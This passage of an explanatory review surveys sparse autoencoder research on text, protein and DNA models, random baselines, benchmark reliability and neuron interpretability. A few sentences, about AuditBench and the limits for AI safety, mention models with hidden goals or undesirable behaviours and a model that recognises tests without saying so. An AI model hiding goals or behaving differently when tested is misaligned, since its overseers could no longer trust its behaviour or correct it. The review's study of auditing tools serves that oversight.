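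The SAE method's lead over the other methods is large on headlines but modest on Yelp, where HypoGeniC predicted ratings slightly better overall, partly by using hypotheses that nearly restate a low rating, such as disappointment with the whole meal. The researchers allowed rival methods up to 50 times the cost and running time of their own. But HypoGeniC used GPT-4o-mini to propose its hypotheses, while the stronger GPT-4o named the SAE latents. A comparison with a newer language model that can read thousands of headlines at once would be a harder test.

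These comparisons are between whole systems, so they don't isolate what the SAE adds. Peng and colleagues mention a better comparison for that, in which the procedure stays the same but selects from the raw numbers of the embedding instead of latents. Using the raw numbers produced worse hypotheses, which makes sense because a single number in an embedding usually has no meaning that GPT-4o could name.

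The method also found patterns that experts had missed in collections they had already studied closely. An earlier study of the speeches had listed 300 two- and three-word phrases typical of one party. Those phrases alone predict a speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61. Movva and colleagues generated 100 hypotheses, of which 33 were confirmed, and adding these raised the AUROC to 0.74. The old list included "oil companies" as a sign of a Democrat without explaining why. The new hypothesis was that the speaker criticises oil companies. For the headlines, all 15 confirmed hypotheses still predicted clicks after the researchers accounted for five that an earlier study had obtained from a language model and checked with human readers.

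Social scientists have begun to build on this work. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the selection step to account for conditions such as policy area, since a theme may be typical of one party on one subject and of the other party on another. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) proposes generating and testing large numbers of such hypotheses in economics. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) uses latents to adjust for differences between texts that could distort estimates of causal effects.

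### Comparing datasets and models' answers

Many questions about text don't involve predicting an outcome. A developer might want to know how a new model's answers differ from an old one's, or what is unusual about a training set. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) compared SAEs with the obvious approach of asking a language model. Two of its authors, Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, had also worked on DeepMind's study of harmful requests, which had disappointing results.

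They passed each text through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded the maximum activation of each latent in Goodfire's SAE across the text. This amounts to checking every text for about 61,000 labelled properties at once. Llama can read texts written by other models, so one SAE is enough to compare any number of models.

To find how two datasets differed, the researchers calculated how often each latent was active in each dataset and ranked the latents by the difference. A language model then relabelled the top 200 and summarised them. For the baseline, a language model compared the answers prompt by prompt, and the researchers summarised or clustered the differences it listed. In both cases, another model checked how common each proposed property was.

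On 1,000 chat prompts, the SAE method found that Grok 4 pointed out ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than any of the nine other leading models in the comparison. The SAE method's hypotheses described larger differences on average than the baseline's and were more concrete, for example "asks a clarifying question" where the baseline proposed "flawed reasoning". The baseline processed two to eight times as many tokens, though this comparison leaves out training the SAE, which Goodfire had already done.

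The SAE had a clearer advantage in finding unexpected correlations. The researchers looked for pairs of latents that occur together far more often than chance but have unrelated labels. They measured this with normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = ln(p₁₂ / (p₁p₂)) / (−ln p₁₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of texts in which each latent is active, and p₁₂ is the share in which both are. NPMI is 0 for unrelated latents and 1 for latents that always occur together. If each latent is active in 2% of texts, both would be active in 0.04% by chance. If both are actually active in 1%, NPMI is ln(25)/4.6, or about 0.70, which is above the 0.6 cut-off the researchers used in one test.

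As a check, the researchers hid a few artificial patterns, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary documents. The SAE method recovered them. A language model that read the whole collection and listed correlations found them only some of the time, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the documents. This is a weakness of asking a model directly, though most of the language-model work used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers chose for its low cost. Having a language model label each document separately and a program count the labels should be more reliable but would cost more.

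The researchers then applied this method to 10,000 training examples for Tulu 3, an open model. Latents for mathematics and lists in the prompts co-occurred with a latent for "hope" in the answers, because many mathematical answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". When the researchers tested Tulu 3 on new prompts, they found that it had learned the phrase and sometimes used it even for programming questions, if they had several parts and a named character. The language-model baseline had missed the pattern. But the phrase was in the formatting instructions that Tulu's developers had described in their own paper, and counting repeated phrases would probably have revealed it too.

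### Finding flaws in labelled data

Smith and colleagues found a similar flaw by accident while preparing their test of harmful-request detection. In an early version, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. They checked the data and found that only the harmless examples contained questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions. A probe trained on this data could have scored well by classifying questions as harmless. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the final test.

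Smith and colleagues also describe a latent that Kantamneni and colleagues found in their study of 113 datasets. One dataset, CoLA, contains sentences that people labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. So many of the labels were wrong that this single latent was about as accurate as the labels. An SAE learns without labels, so the latent cannot have copied the annotators' mistakes. Sentences where the latent and the label disagree are therefore good ones to check again.

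Kantamneni and colleagues then showed that simpler methods could reveal similar problems. One method, which takes little computation, is to train an ordinary linear probe on the flawed dataset, run it over a large body of general text and read the passages with the highest scores. If the top passages for a probe meant to detect harmless requests are questions of every kind, the flaw is obvious. For the question marks, even counting the punctuation in each dataset would probably have been enough.

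The SAE is still somewhat more convenient, because it can list several flaws separately, whereas a probe's top passages may show only the largest. Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have noticed the question marks with only linear probes, although they thought they might have found the problem without SAEs given more time. The SAE probably led to the discovery days or weeks sooner.

### Matching statements across notations

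An SAE can also help compare texts that look nothing alike. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (October 2026), Yang, Meng and colleagues tried to match items from one formal system with their counterparts in another. The items included theorems written for different proof-checking programs, computer programs in seven languages, and categories in databases.

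In their method, Gemma 2 9B reads each item, and the researchers average its latents' strengths over the item's tokens. They then multiply each latent by a weight that depends on how rare it is:

weight = ln(N / (1 + n))

N is the number of items and n is the number that activate the latent. Negative weights are set to zero. Among 1,000 items, a latent active on 999 gets a weight of 0, and one active on nine gets 4.6. Search engines have long used the same idea to ignore words such as "the". The predicted match is the candidate whose weighted latents are most similar to the original item's.

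The following scores are mean reciprocal ranks. An item scores 1 if its true counterpart ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, 1/3 if third, and so on. "Dense" means the same model's activations without an SAE.

| Task | Matching words and characters | Dense | SAE with rarity weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems, Lean 4 to Isabelle | 0.825 | 0.912 | 0.961 |
| Theorems, Lean 4 to HOL Light | 0.741 | 0.539 | 0.898 |
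| Theorems, Lean 4 to Metamath | 0.615 | 0.210 | 0.661 |
| Programs, seven languages | 0.468 | 0.454 | 0.464 |
| Chinese to English terms | 0.230 | 0.650 | 0.754 |

With Gemma, the SAE method beat dense activations on every task. With Llama 3.1 8B, it did so on every measure except one for computer programs (0.442 against 0.451). The gain was largest where the two notations look very different.

The results against other baselines are more mixed. Simple word matching did slightly better than the SAE method on programs, which often keep the same variable names across languages. Once the researchers removed the component that all the vectors share, dense activations nearly matched the SAE method on some tasks and slightly beat it on the Chinese terms. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model trained for retrieval, beat the SAE method on 8 of 15 measures and scored 0.97 to 0.99 on most of the theorems. Yang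 and colleagues suggest that it may have memorised these public datasets. That is possible, but Gemma may have been trained on them too.

The rarity weights matter as much as the SAE. Without them, the latents did worse than dense activations in 15 of 18 comparisons. The weights alone were not enough, because a random dictionary with the same weighting always did worse than dense activations. The SAE seems to help by separating properties that nearly all items share from those that distinguish them. When the researchers looked for the counterpart of "trainstation", two latents for railways and stations accounted for 93% of the similarity to the right answer, while the dense method's first choice was a category for car engines.

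### Does the distinction predict where SAEs work?

The idea behind Peng and colleagues' distinction is older than their paper, since learning without labels was always the main reason to expect discoveries from SAEs. They set out to reconcile existing results, so those results cannot also test the distinction. A fairer test is whether it fits other results.

| Result | Did the user know the concept? | Did SAEs add much? | Does it fit? |
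|---|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets | Yes | No | Yes, but used to form the distinction |
| Steering in AxBench | Yes | No | Yes, but used to form the distinction |
| Hypotheses about headlines, reviews and speeches | No | Yes | Yes, but used to form the distinction |
| Differences between models' answers | No | Yes, compared with asking a language model | Yes |
| Personal data at Rakuten | Yes | Yes, compared with other probes | No |
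| Searching for texts with a named property | Yes | Usually as good as or better than the baselines | No |
| Hidden behaviours in AuditBench | No | Little | No |

Jiang and colleagues searched for text in which a model is stuck in a repetitive loop. Ordinary embeddings returned a document about loops, while the SAE returned one that repeated itself. Combining the SAE with the best baseline worked better than either alone. In this search, the user names the property but has no labelled examples to train a probe on. For known concepts, the lack of such examples may be a better sign that an SAE will help.

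AuditBench is the more serious exception, because Peng and colleagues suggest using SAEs to study what undesirable behaviours language models have. They could reply that the benchmark's SAE tool was limited. But the tasks also differ in a way that the known/unknown distinction leaves out. HypotheSAEs uses click rates or star ratings to select 20 latents from a thousand, and dataset comparison selects latents by how much they differ between two collections. The AuditBench agent had no such measure, so it had to guess which latents in a list of active ones mattered.

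On this evidence, SAEs are most useful for discovery when there are many texts, a way to rank the latents, and an easy way to check each suggestion. Peng and colleagues point to some positive results for known concepts, so the exceptions in the table count more against a strict reading of their distinction than against their advice to try SAEs on open-ended questions.

### Learning about data is not learning about a model

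Most of this work uses language models to study text rather than the models themselves. HypotheSAEs uses only embeddings, and its findings are about readers, diners and politicians. Smith and colleagues said that with their question-mark latent, they were interested in a property of the data, so an SAE from any reasonable model would have worked.

For AI safety, these successes are weak evidence that latents reveal how a model reasons, or that an SAE would expose a hidden goal. A latent can lead to a correct hypothesis about headlines without matching a concept that the model uses, because it only has to suggest a description that passes the test on new texts. Claims about a model's reasoning are also harder to check, because nobody can label a model's reasoning the way GPT-4o-mini labels headlines.

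Studying data can still make models safer. Peng and colleagues cite work that applied SAEs to human preference data, which developers use to train reward models. In that data, people often preferred toxic answers and often rejected answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. A developer who learned this before training could fix the data instead of searching for the resulting bias in a finished model. The Tulu 3 case shows that patterns in training data can also help predict a model's behaviour, and anyone can test such a prediction by prompting the model.

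These methods can find only what appears in the text, however, so they could miss a model that recognises tests without mentioning it.

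## Scientific findings from biological models

Claims about proteins are easier to check than claims about a language model's reasoning. Experts have recorded what many parts of proteins and genomes do, and laboratories can test claims that no database covers. Even experts struggle to read the sequence of amino acids in a protein or of chemical units in DNA, but a model trained on millions of these sequences may have learned patterns that no biologist has described.

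Prompting, the baseline that did best in steering, is also unavailable for biological models. Goodfire notes in *Interpreting Evo 2* (2025) that nobody can give instructions in words to a DNA model that "only speaks nucleotide".

The following scale grades findings by how well people have checked them. It does not measure what the SAE added, since a simpler analysis might have produced a finding with the same grade.

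| Grade | What it requires | Cases described below |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rediscovers something known | A latent matches what a database already records | Binding sites in proteins; viral DNA in bacteria |
| 2. Proposes something new | A latent suggests a claim that nobody has established | Unrecorded binding sites in some bacterial enzymes |
| 3. Confirmed on independent data | The claim holds on data that played no part in finding it | Silenced latents in damaged proteins; DNA fragment length in Alzheimer's disease (weakly) |
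| 4. Confirmed by experiment | Someone runs a new experiment to test the claim | None |
| 5. Changes practice | Doctors, biologists or engineers work differently | None |

### Protein language models

A protein language model learns by filling in gaps in amino acid sequences. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on all six layers of the smallest version of ESM-2, a popular protein language model. They compared the latents with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins reviewed by experts. The concepts included binding sites, where a protein attaches to another molecule.

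Many latents were narrower than the database's annotations, which made the usual scores misleading. One latent activates on two particular amino acids in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. It was never active outside the annotated stretches, so its precision was 1.0. But the annotation covers hundreds of amino acids in each protein, and the latent was active on only 1.1% of them, a recall of 0.011. Simon and Zou therefore counted an annotated stretch as found if the latent was active anywhere in it. This raised the recall to 1.0 and the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, from about 0.02 to 1.0.

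A latent or neuron matched a concept if its F1 score was above 0.5 on two separate sets of 25,000 proteins.

| | Neurons | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Number per layer | 320 | 10,240 |
| Matches in the best layer | 46 | 2,548 |
| Share that matched | 14% | 25% |
| Different concepts matched | 15 | 143 |

Much of the gap between 46 and 2,548 arises because there are 32 times as many latents as neurons, so the number of different concepts matched is more informative. That number is unlikely to be due to chance, because SAEs trained on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights matched none of those concepts. The shuffled copy did yield hundreds of latents for individual amino acids, which anyone can read from the sequence.

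These matches are all rediscoveries, and an older method, studying attention, had already found some of the same information in protein models. Attention is the mechanism that determines which parts of a sequence a model combines. The review *From conservation scores to language models* describes studies in which some parts of this mechanism directed up to 51% of their attention to binding sites, compared with a background rate of 4.8%. Simon and Zou compared latents only with neurons and the shuffled model, not with linear probes, which usually did better than latents at detecting known concepts in language models.

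Simon and Zou also tested whether latents affect the model's predictions. In collagen, every third amino acid is glycine, and three latents responded to this pattern. When the researchers turned these latents up at a single glycine, the model became more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. Latents for glycine in general affected only the edited position. This is good evidence that the first three latents represent the repeating pattern, but biologists already knew about the pattern.

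Bonnie Berger's group at MIT found similar matches in work published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Many latents from its SAEs on ESM-2 closely matched terms in the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what proteins do. The group also used transcoders, a variant of SAEs that tracks how information changes from one layer to the next. Berger described new discoveries as a possibility, telling MIT News that identifying such features "has the potential to reveal novel biological insights".

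The group used Claude to label what it found. In Lius's *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent*, James Fraser, an outside biophysicist, called the work "really cool" but questioned its practicality, since one AI interprets another and people then need more AI to interpret the result. The scale of automatic labelling has grown since then. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses an SAE for a newer protein model, and GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 of the SAE's latents, assigning 1,189 to catalytic function.

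### Did unmatched latents lead to anything new?

Swiss-Prot concepts matched fewer than 20% of Simon and Zou's latents overall. The others might represent something that biologists have missed, something known that Swiss-Prot doesn't label, or nothing useful. The researchers had Claude describe 1,200 randomly chosen latents and predict how active each would be on new proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.72. But Claude could also read database information about each protein, so its success may depend partly on what biologists had already recorded.

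Simon and Zou came closest to new annotations by examining proteins that activated a latent but lacked the expected label. One latent responds to a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. Another database, InterPro, did list the pattern for the remaining protein, so the latent revealed a gap in Swiss-Prot but not an annotation new to biology. Another latent revealed a similar gap for a family of enzymes that cut proteins.

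Simon and Zou used a third latent to propose where some bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium. Swiss-Prot records these sites for one protein that activates the latent, and the researchers inferred that related positions in other proteins have the same function. The proposal is new, but they say it needs further validation.

Reviewers of the preprint on PREreview, a site where scientists comment on new research, argued that simpler tools could probably supply the missing labels. The most obvious is BLAST, which searches for proteins with similar sequences so that a biologist can compare their annotations. The reviewers asked whether BLAST had failed on the Nudix protein and whether a database of automatic annotations already contained the label. The preprint reports neither check. The objection is strong because Simon and Zou themselves cite evidence that protein models mainly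 learn patterns that evolution has preserved across related proteins, and sequence comparison uses the same patterns.

In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams and colleagues (2025) looked for latents that help predict a protein's properties but have no known function, and suggested that these play a part in unknown mechanisms. A laboratory could test this suggestion once someone had turned it into a specific claim about a protein.

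*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compares latents with laboratory measurements. For each mutation, the researchers counted the positions in the protein at which it pushed a latent below its normal activity. The more positions a mutation affected, the more function the protein had lost in deep mutational scanning, which measures the effects of many mutations. The researchers had not used these measurements in training, so the link holds on independent data. But the finding is more about how the model represents damage than about a new biological mechanism, and protein models could already predict mutation effects well without an SAE.

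*ProtSAE* (2025) uses annotations during training to make each SAE latent correspond more closely to one biological concept. This may produce better labels, but it also directs the SAE towards concepts biologists have already described, which makes it less suitable for finding unknown ones.

### Evo 2 and viral DNA in bacteria

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, trained the DNA model Evo 2 on genomes from all domains of life. Goodfire trained an SAE on layer 26 of the 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version. Some of the SAE's latents corresponded to the protein-coding parts of genes, the boundaries of those parts, and viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. Others corresponded to the shapes that proteins fold into, although Evo 2 was trained only on DNA.

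The researchers' method of labelling latents favoured rediscovery. Mukherjee explains in a blog post that they started with known concepts and searched for latents that matched them. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* also ranks latents by how accurately they identify known concepts. A latent for something biologists had never described would not appear in such a ranking.

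In *LAMBDA*, an independent group, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), tested one of the Evo 2 latents that responds to prophages, stretches of DNA that viruses have inserted into bacterial genomes. They scanned 80 bacterial genomes with 386 known prophages and scored each method by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing.

| Method | What it uses | MCC |
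|---|---|---|
| geNomad | Similarity to known genes, plus a neural network | 0.794 |
| PHASTER | Similarity to known viruses, plus gene structure | 0.786 |
| Classifier on Evo 2 | The model's activations and labelled examples | 0.680 |
| ProkBERT-mini | A fine-tuned DNA model with 110 million parameters | 0.658 |
| SAE latent | One latent from Evo 2 | 0.636 |

The latent detected prophages fairly well, given that no one had trained it to do so. But existing software detects them better, and biologists who want to use Evo 2 would do better with an ordinary classifier. The latent also worked much better on some genomes than on others. The researchers suggest that Evo 2 may not have learned enough about some bacteria, or that it may spread its information about prophages over more than one latent.

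They also combined predictions from many DNA models to look for new prophages. This produced 305 candidate regions outside the published annotations, and 22 of them looked likely to be prophages on manual review. The candidates are unconfirmed, but they suggest that classifiers can also find prophages that annotators missed.

In a later project on Evo 2, Goodfire trained a supervised probe on the model's activations, without SAE latents, to predict which genetic variants cause disease. Goodfire calls the predictions state of the art and is the only source here for that claim. It has also tried to design new protein structures by steering Evo 2 with latents, but it reports only early signs of success.

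### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

The boldest claim of a discovery comes from Goodfire's work with Prima Mente, a company that builds AI models for neuroscience. On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained for general use). Prima Mente is a Goodfire customer, according to Goodfire's *Customer Story*, and the evidence for the finding comes from Goodfire's own account.

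Blood contains fragments of DNA released by cells. Prima Mente trained its model, Pleiades, on such fragments and other human DNA, including data on methylation, chemical tags that help regulate genes. It then trained a classifier on the model's activations to detect Alzheimer's disease, using blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, so Goodfire expected the classifier to rely mainly on methylation.

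Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes an investigation with four steps:

1. Probes showed that the activations accurately encoded both the methylation and the length of a fragment, but held less information about where in the genome it came from.
2. Goodfire trained an SAE on the model's last layer and used attribution to estimate how much each latent affected the classifier. Nine latents accounted for most of its performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.
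3. A separate analysis of the activations, which did not use the SAE, found that fragments of different lengths lay along a U-shaped curve. The curve had distinctive points near 147 and 167 DNA units, two lengths that reflect how DNA wraps around proteins in a cell.
4. Goodfire built a simple classifier from length statistics alone. It started with seven statistics for each of 354 regions of the genome, or 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that proved useful most consistently.

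It then tested this classifier, and similar ones based on other measurements, on 25 people from a different study.

| Measurements used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

SAEs therefore contributed to the finding. The probes showed that Pleiades represented fragment length, but only the SAE and attribution showed that the disease classifier relied on it. It is less clear that Goodfire needed them. The probes had already singled out methylation and fragment length as the two best-represented signals. A researcher could have built a simple classifier from each, as Goodfire eventually did, and seen that length worked better. A researcher could also have measured how closely the original classifier's scores followed the average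 fragment length in each sample, which Goodfire doesn't report trying.

Someone could also have found the pattern without Pleiades. Cancer researchers were already using fragment length for early detection, and the final classifier needs only standard statistics on the fragments. Goodfire says nobody had systematically applied this approach to Alzheimer's disease. Studying the model may have led people to try it sooner, which is a real contribution if the result holds up.

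The result is still weak. With only 25 people in the test, the interval for fragment length runs from barely better than guessing to almost perfect, and it overlaps widely with the one for methylation. The final classifier did no better than chance on a separate Parkinson's disease dataset (0.51), which is some evidence that it does not simply detect neurodegeneration in general. But Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how researchers collected the data, or some other difference between patients and healthy people. It says tests in larger groups are under way. Even if those succeed, laboratory experiments would still have to establish whether and how the disease changes fragment length.

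## Comparison with random directions and plain neurons

Most of the methods compared with SAEs so far, such as probes, prompts and text searches, are different kinds of tool. Two alternatives that take less compute are more like an SAE. One is a partly random dictionary, which tests how much the SAE's training matters. The other is the model's own neurons, which need no further training. If either does about as well as an SAE, a good score for the SAE is weak evidence that it has found the model's own features.

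### Gaps in a dictionary

Absorption is one of several known ways that latents can fail to match features. A latent for a general concept stays inactive on some examples because a latent for a more specific concept fires instead. Suppose a model has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Their directions are at right angles, and both have strength 1 on "short". An SAE with a separate latent for each feature would need a total strength of 2 to reconstruct this vector. If the "short" latent instead points halfway between the two features, it can reconstruct the vector alone with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is just as good and the sparsity penalty is lower, so training pushes towards this solution. The "starts with S" latent then fires on most words that start with S, but not on "short". The Arabic latent that failed to fire on some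 instances of "al-" is a real example of absorption.

A latent can also miss a concept without another latent taking its place. For example, a TopK SAE that keeps 50 latents per token drops a concept whose latent ranks 51st, even if an auditor is looking for it. The "living room" latent failed in a different way, since it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

Another problem is that SAEs trained from different random starting weights can learn different dictionaries. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) point out that this makes it unclear whether latents reflect the model or the training procedure. In their tests on artificial data with known features, dictionaries from separate runs agreed more closely when they also matched the known features more closely (correlation 0.90). Disagreement between runs is therefore a warning sign, although two runs can also agree on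 the same mistake.

### Recovering features that researchers planted

Nobody has a list of a real model's features, so researchers test SAEs on artificial activations built from features they choose. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They tested four popular SAE designs and gave each the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active latents.

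In the more realistic version of the test, the most common features appeared in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about three in a million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well while missing most features because a few common features account for most of the activity. With the frequencies in this test, the most common 8% of features make up about 55% of all activity. The SAEs recovered these and missed almost all the rare ones. This matters a lot for anyone who wants a complete inventory of a model's concepts, since the concepts behind a rare but dangerous behaviour may also be rare.

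In a simpler version where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the activations contained enough information to find them. The other three designs recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance.

But TopK's success depended on the setting. Choi and colleagues ran a similar test with 768 dimensions, about 60 active features and equal feature frequencies. They matched each true feature with a latent and averaged the cosine between the two directions across pairs, where 1 means perfect recovery.

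| Number of true features | Standard ReLU SAE | TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

The last TopK score is not far above what random directions would get. Nobody knows which setting is closest to a real language model, so neither 7–9% nor 99.9% is an estimate of what SAEs recover in practice. Both tests also assume that activations are sums of feature directions, as the superposition hypothesis does. If real models represent some concepts in another way, the tests could overstate how well SAEs perform.

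Some of these failures may be fixable. An SAE's encoder calculates all the strengths in one step, which is fast but inaccurate. When Choi and colleagues took a ReLU SAE that had learned 3,072 directions well and calculated the best strengths for each input separately, the correlation with the true strengths rose from 0.83 to 0.98. With 12,288 features, where the directions were mostly wrong, the correlation stayed below 0.2. Their new method calculates strengths separately for each input throughout training, and recovered nearly all the features in all 16 settings tested. On real vision and language models, its dictionaries were 17.6% more consistent between runs than the average for six SAE designs. The method needs more computation for each input, and a consistent dictionary could still be no better than a probe at a practical task.

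### Partly random dictionaries

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines that could learn only in part:

- In the frozen decoder, each latent has a random direction that never changes. Training can still adjust what activates it.
- In the frozen encoder, random weights determine which inputs a latent responds to. Training adjusts only its threshold and its direction.
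- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction starts out random and can move, but its cosine with the starting direction has to stay at 0.8 or above.

The main experiments used a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. The researchers report the following headline scores.

| Measure | What it tests | Trained SAEs | Partly random baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | How much of the variance the SAE explains | 0.85 | 0.79 |
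| Interpretability | Whether a latent's label predicts where it is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | Whether a few latents can detect a known concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | Whether changing latents alters one fact about something but not others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Trained SAEs did slightly better on three of the four measures. But if a partly random dictionary gets 0.87 for interpretability, a score of 0.90 cannot be strong evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts.

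How damaging this result is depends on how random the baselines are. Korznikov and colleagues report that the soft-frozen version lost about 6% in reconstruction, which matches the gap in the table. However, training can still change that version a good deal. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, so two random directions are usually almost at right angles. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random start can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Each latent can therefore move a long way towards a useful direction. The other two baselines are stricter, but each still trains about half of the SAE's weights.

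The researchers suspect that ordinary SAEs behave much like the soft-frozen version. They noticed that the loss stops falling early in training, while many directions are still close to their initial values. If so, training may improve reconstruction through many small adjustments without greatly changing what each latent means.

Trained directions clearly outperformed random ones when Yang and colleagues matched theorems and, for one of two models, in Farrell and colleagues' unlearning experiment, so training an SAE does help with some practical tasks. The results from random baselines are therefore stronger evidence against the standard measures than against SAEs.

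### SAEs on untrained models

Other researchers had already randomised the language model instead of the SAE. In work from early 2025, they trained SAEs on the activations of models with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Many of the latents still looked interpretable, and the usual average scores often did not distinguish them from the latents of SAEs trained on the activations of trained models.

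The structure may come from the text itself. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word, and a language model will label it correctly. This would also explain why Simon and Zou's SAEs on a shuffled protein model learned latents for single amino acids, which are visible in the input, but none for biological concepts.

This means that an interpretable latent need not reflect anything the model has learned. However, the researchers said that some latents of trained models clearly come from learned computation, so not all are artefacts of the text. Average interpretability scores hide the difference because a latent for one common word can score as well as a latent for a subtle idea. Researchers could check for artefacts by training the same SAE on a randomised copy of the model and discounting any latents that also appear there.

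### How reliable the benchmarks are

Researchers usually use SAEBench, a standard set of tests, to compare new SAE designs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), Chanin examined six of its tests and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them to evaluate SAEs.

Both are based on SHIFT, the method for removing gender from a classifier of professions. The first, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), starts with a deliberately biased probe, such as one trained on data in which all doctors are men. It measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers remove the latents most linked to gender. The second, Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), removes the latents that matter most to a probe for one class and checks whether probes for related classes still work.

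When 500 latents were removed, SCR and TPP scores both fell as the SAEs trained for longer, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. On artificial data with known features, better SAEs tended to get lower SCR scores when many latents were removed. TPP scores also varied widely when Chanin repeated the test on the same SAE. With 50 latents removed, the average TPP score was 0.094, but two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be reliable.

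The other tests gave steadier results but were still poor at distinguishing similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design, each from three random starts. Only seven of 34 measures showed a difference between the variants that was clearly larger than the noise, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On nine others, the best variant was different for each random start. A team that trained each variant once could therefore have reported an improvement that was due to chance.

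Large differences between designs are easier to detect. When Chanin compared very different SAEs, the rankings from different measures correlated moderately, at 0.44 on average, compared with 0.08 for similar SAEs. The most reliable practical test used the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues had collected, on which SAE probes rarely beat ordinary probes.

Claims of steady progress from one SAE design to the next are therefore poorly supported. Reconstruction separates designs best, but Korznikov and colleagues showed that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without recovering the true features. Most tests that are closer to what people want from an SAE are too noisy to detect small improvements. However, by Chanin's estimates, the 0.03 gap in interpretability between trained SAEs and the random baselines is larger than the noise, so it is probably real, though small.

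### The case for reading neurons directly

SAEs would be unnecessary for many purposes if people could read a model's neurons directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argued that people mostly can. He had helped establish the opposite view by co-writing the 2020 paper about a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He later started the OpenAI project that first used language models to label neurons.

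Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Because the V-shape description fits these other cases, it is more convincing than a phrase invented to cover only cats and cars. Cammarata also reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original image model were easy to interpret. After he improved the model's architecture without changing its size or training data, 99–100% of them were.

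His alternative to superposition is called recursive generalization. During training, a neuron adds new patterns, each related to an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think the neuron's meanings were unrelated. Under superposition, the meanings would be unrelated, and they would share a neuron only because they seldom occur together.

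These explanations lead to different predictions about smaller networks. If superposition is right, a smaller network should have more neurons that mix unrelated things, because it has less room. Cammarata trained image models across a 300-fold range of sizes and says that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader categories instead. For example, a small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for different kinds of car.

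His evidence about language models is more preliminary. In 2023, his OpenAI project could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons. In Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, neurons can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each end of this range is called a "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

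Cammarata thinks that larger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. If so, some of the early evidence for SAEs applies only to small models. In Bricken and colleagues' blind test, the neurons that scored much worse than latents came from a one-layer model with only 512 neurons.

### Testing descriptions of neurons

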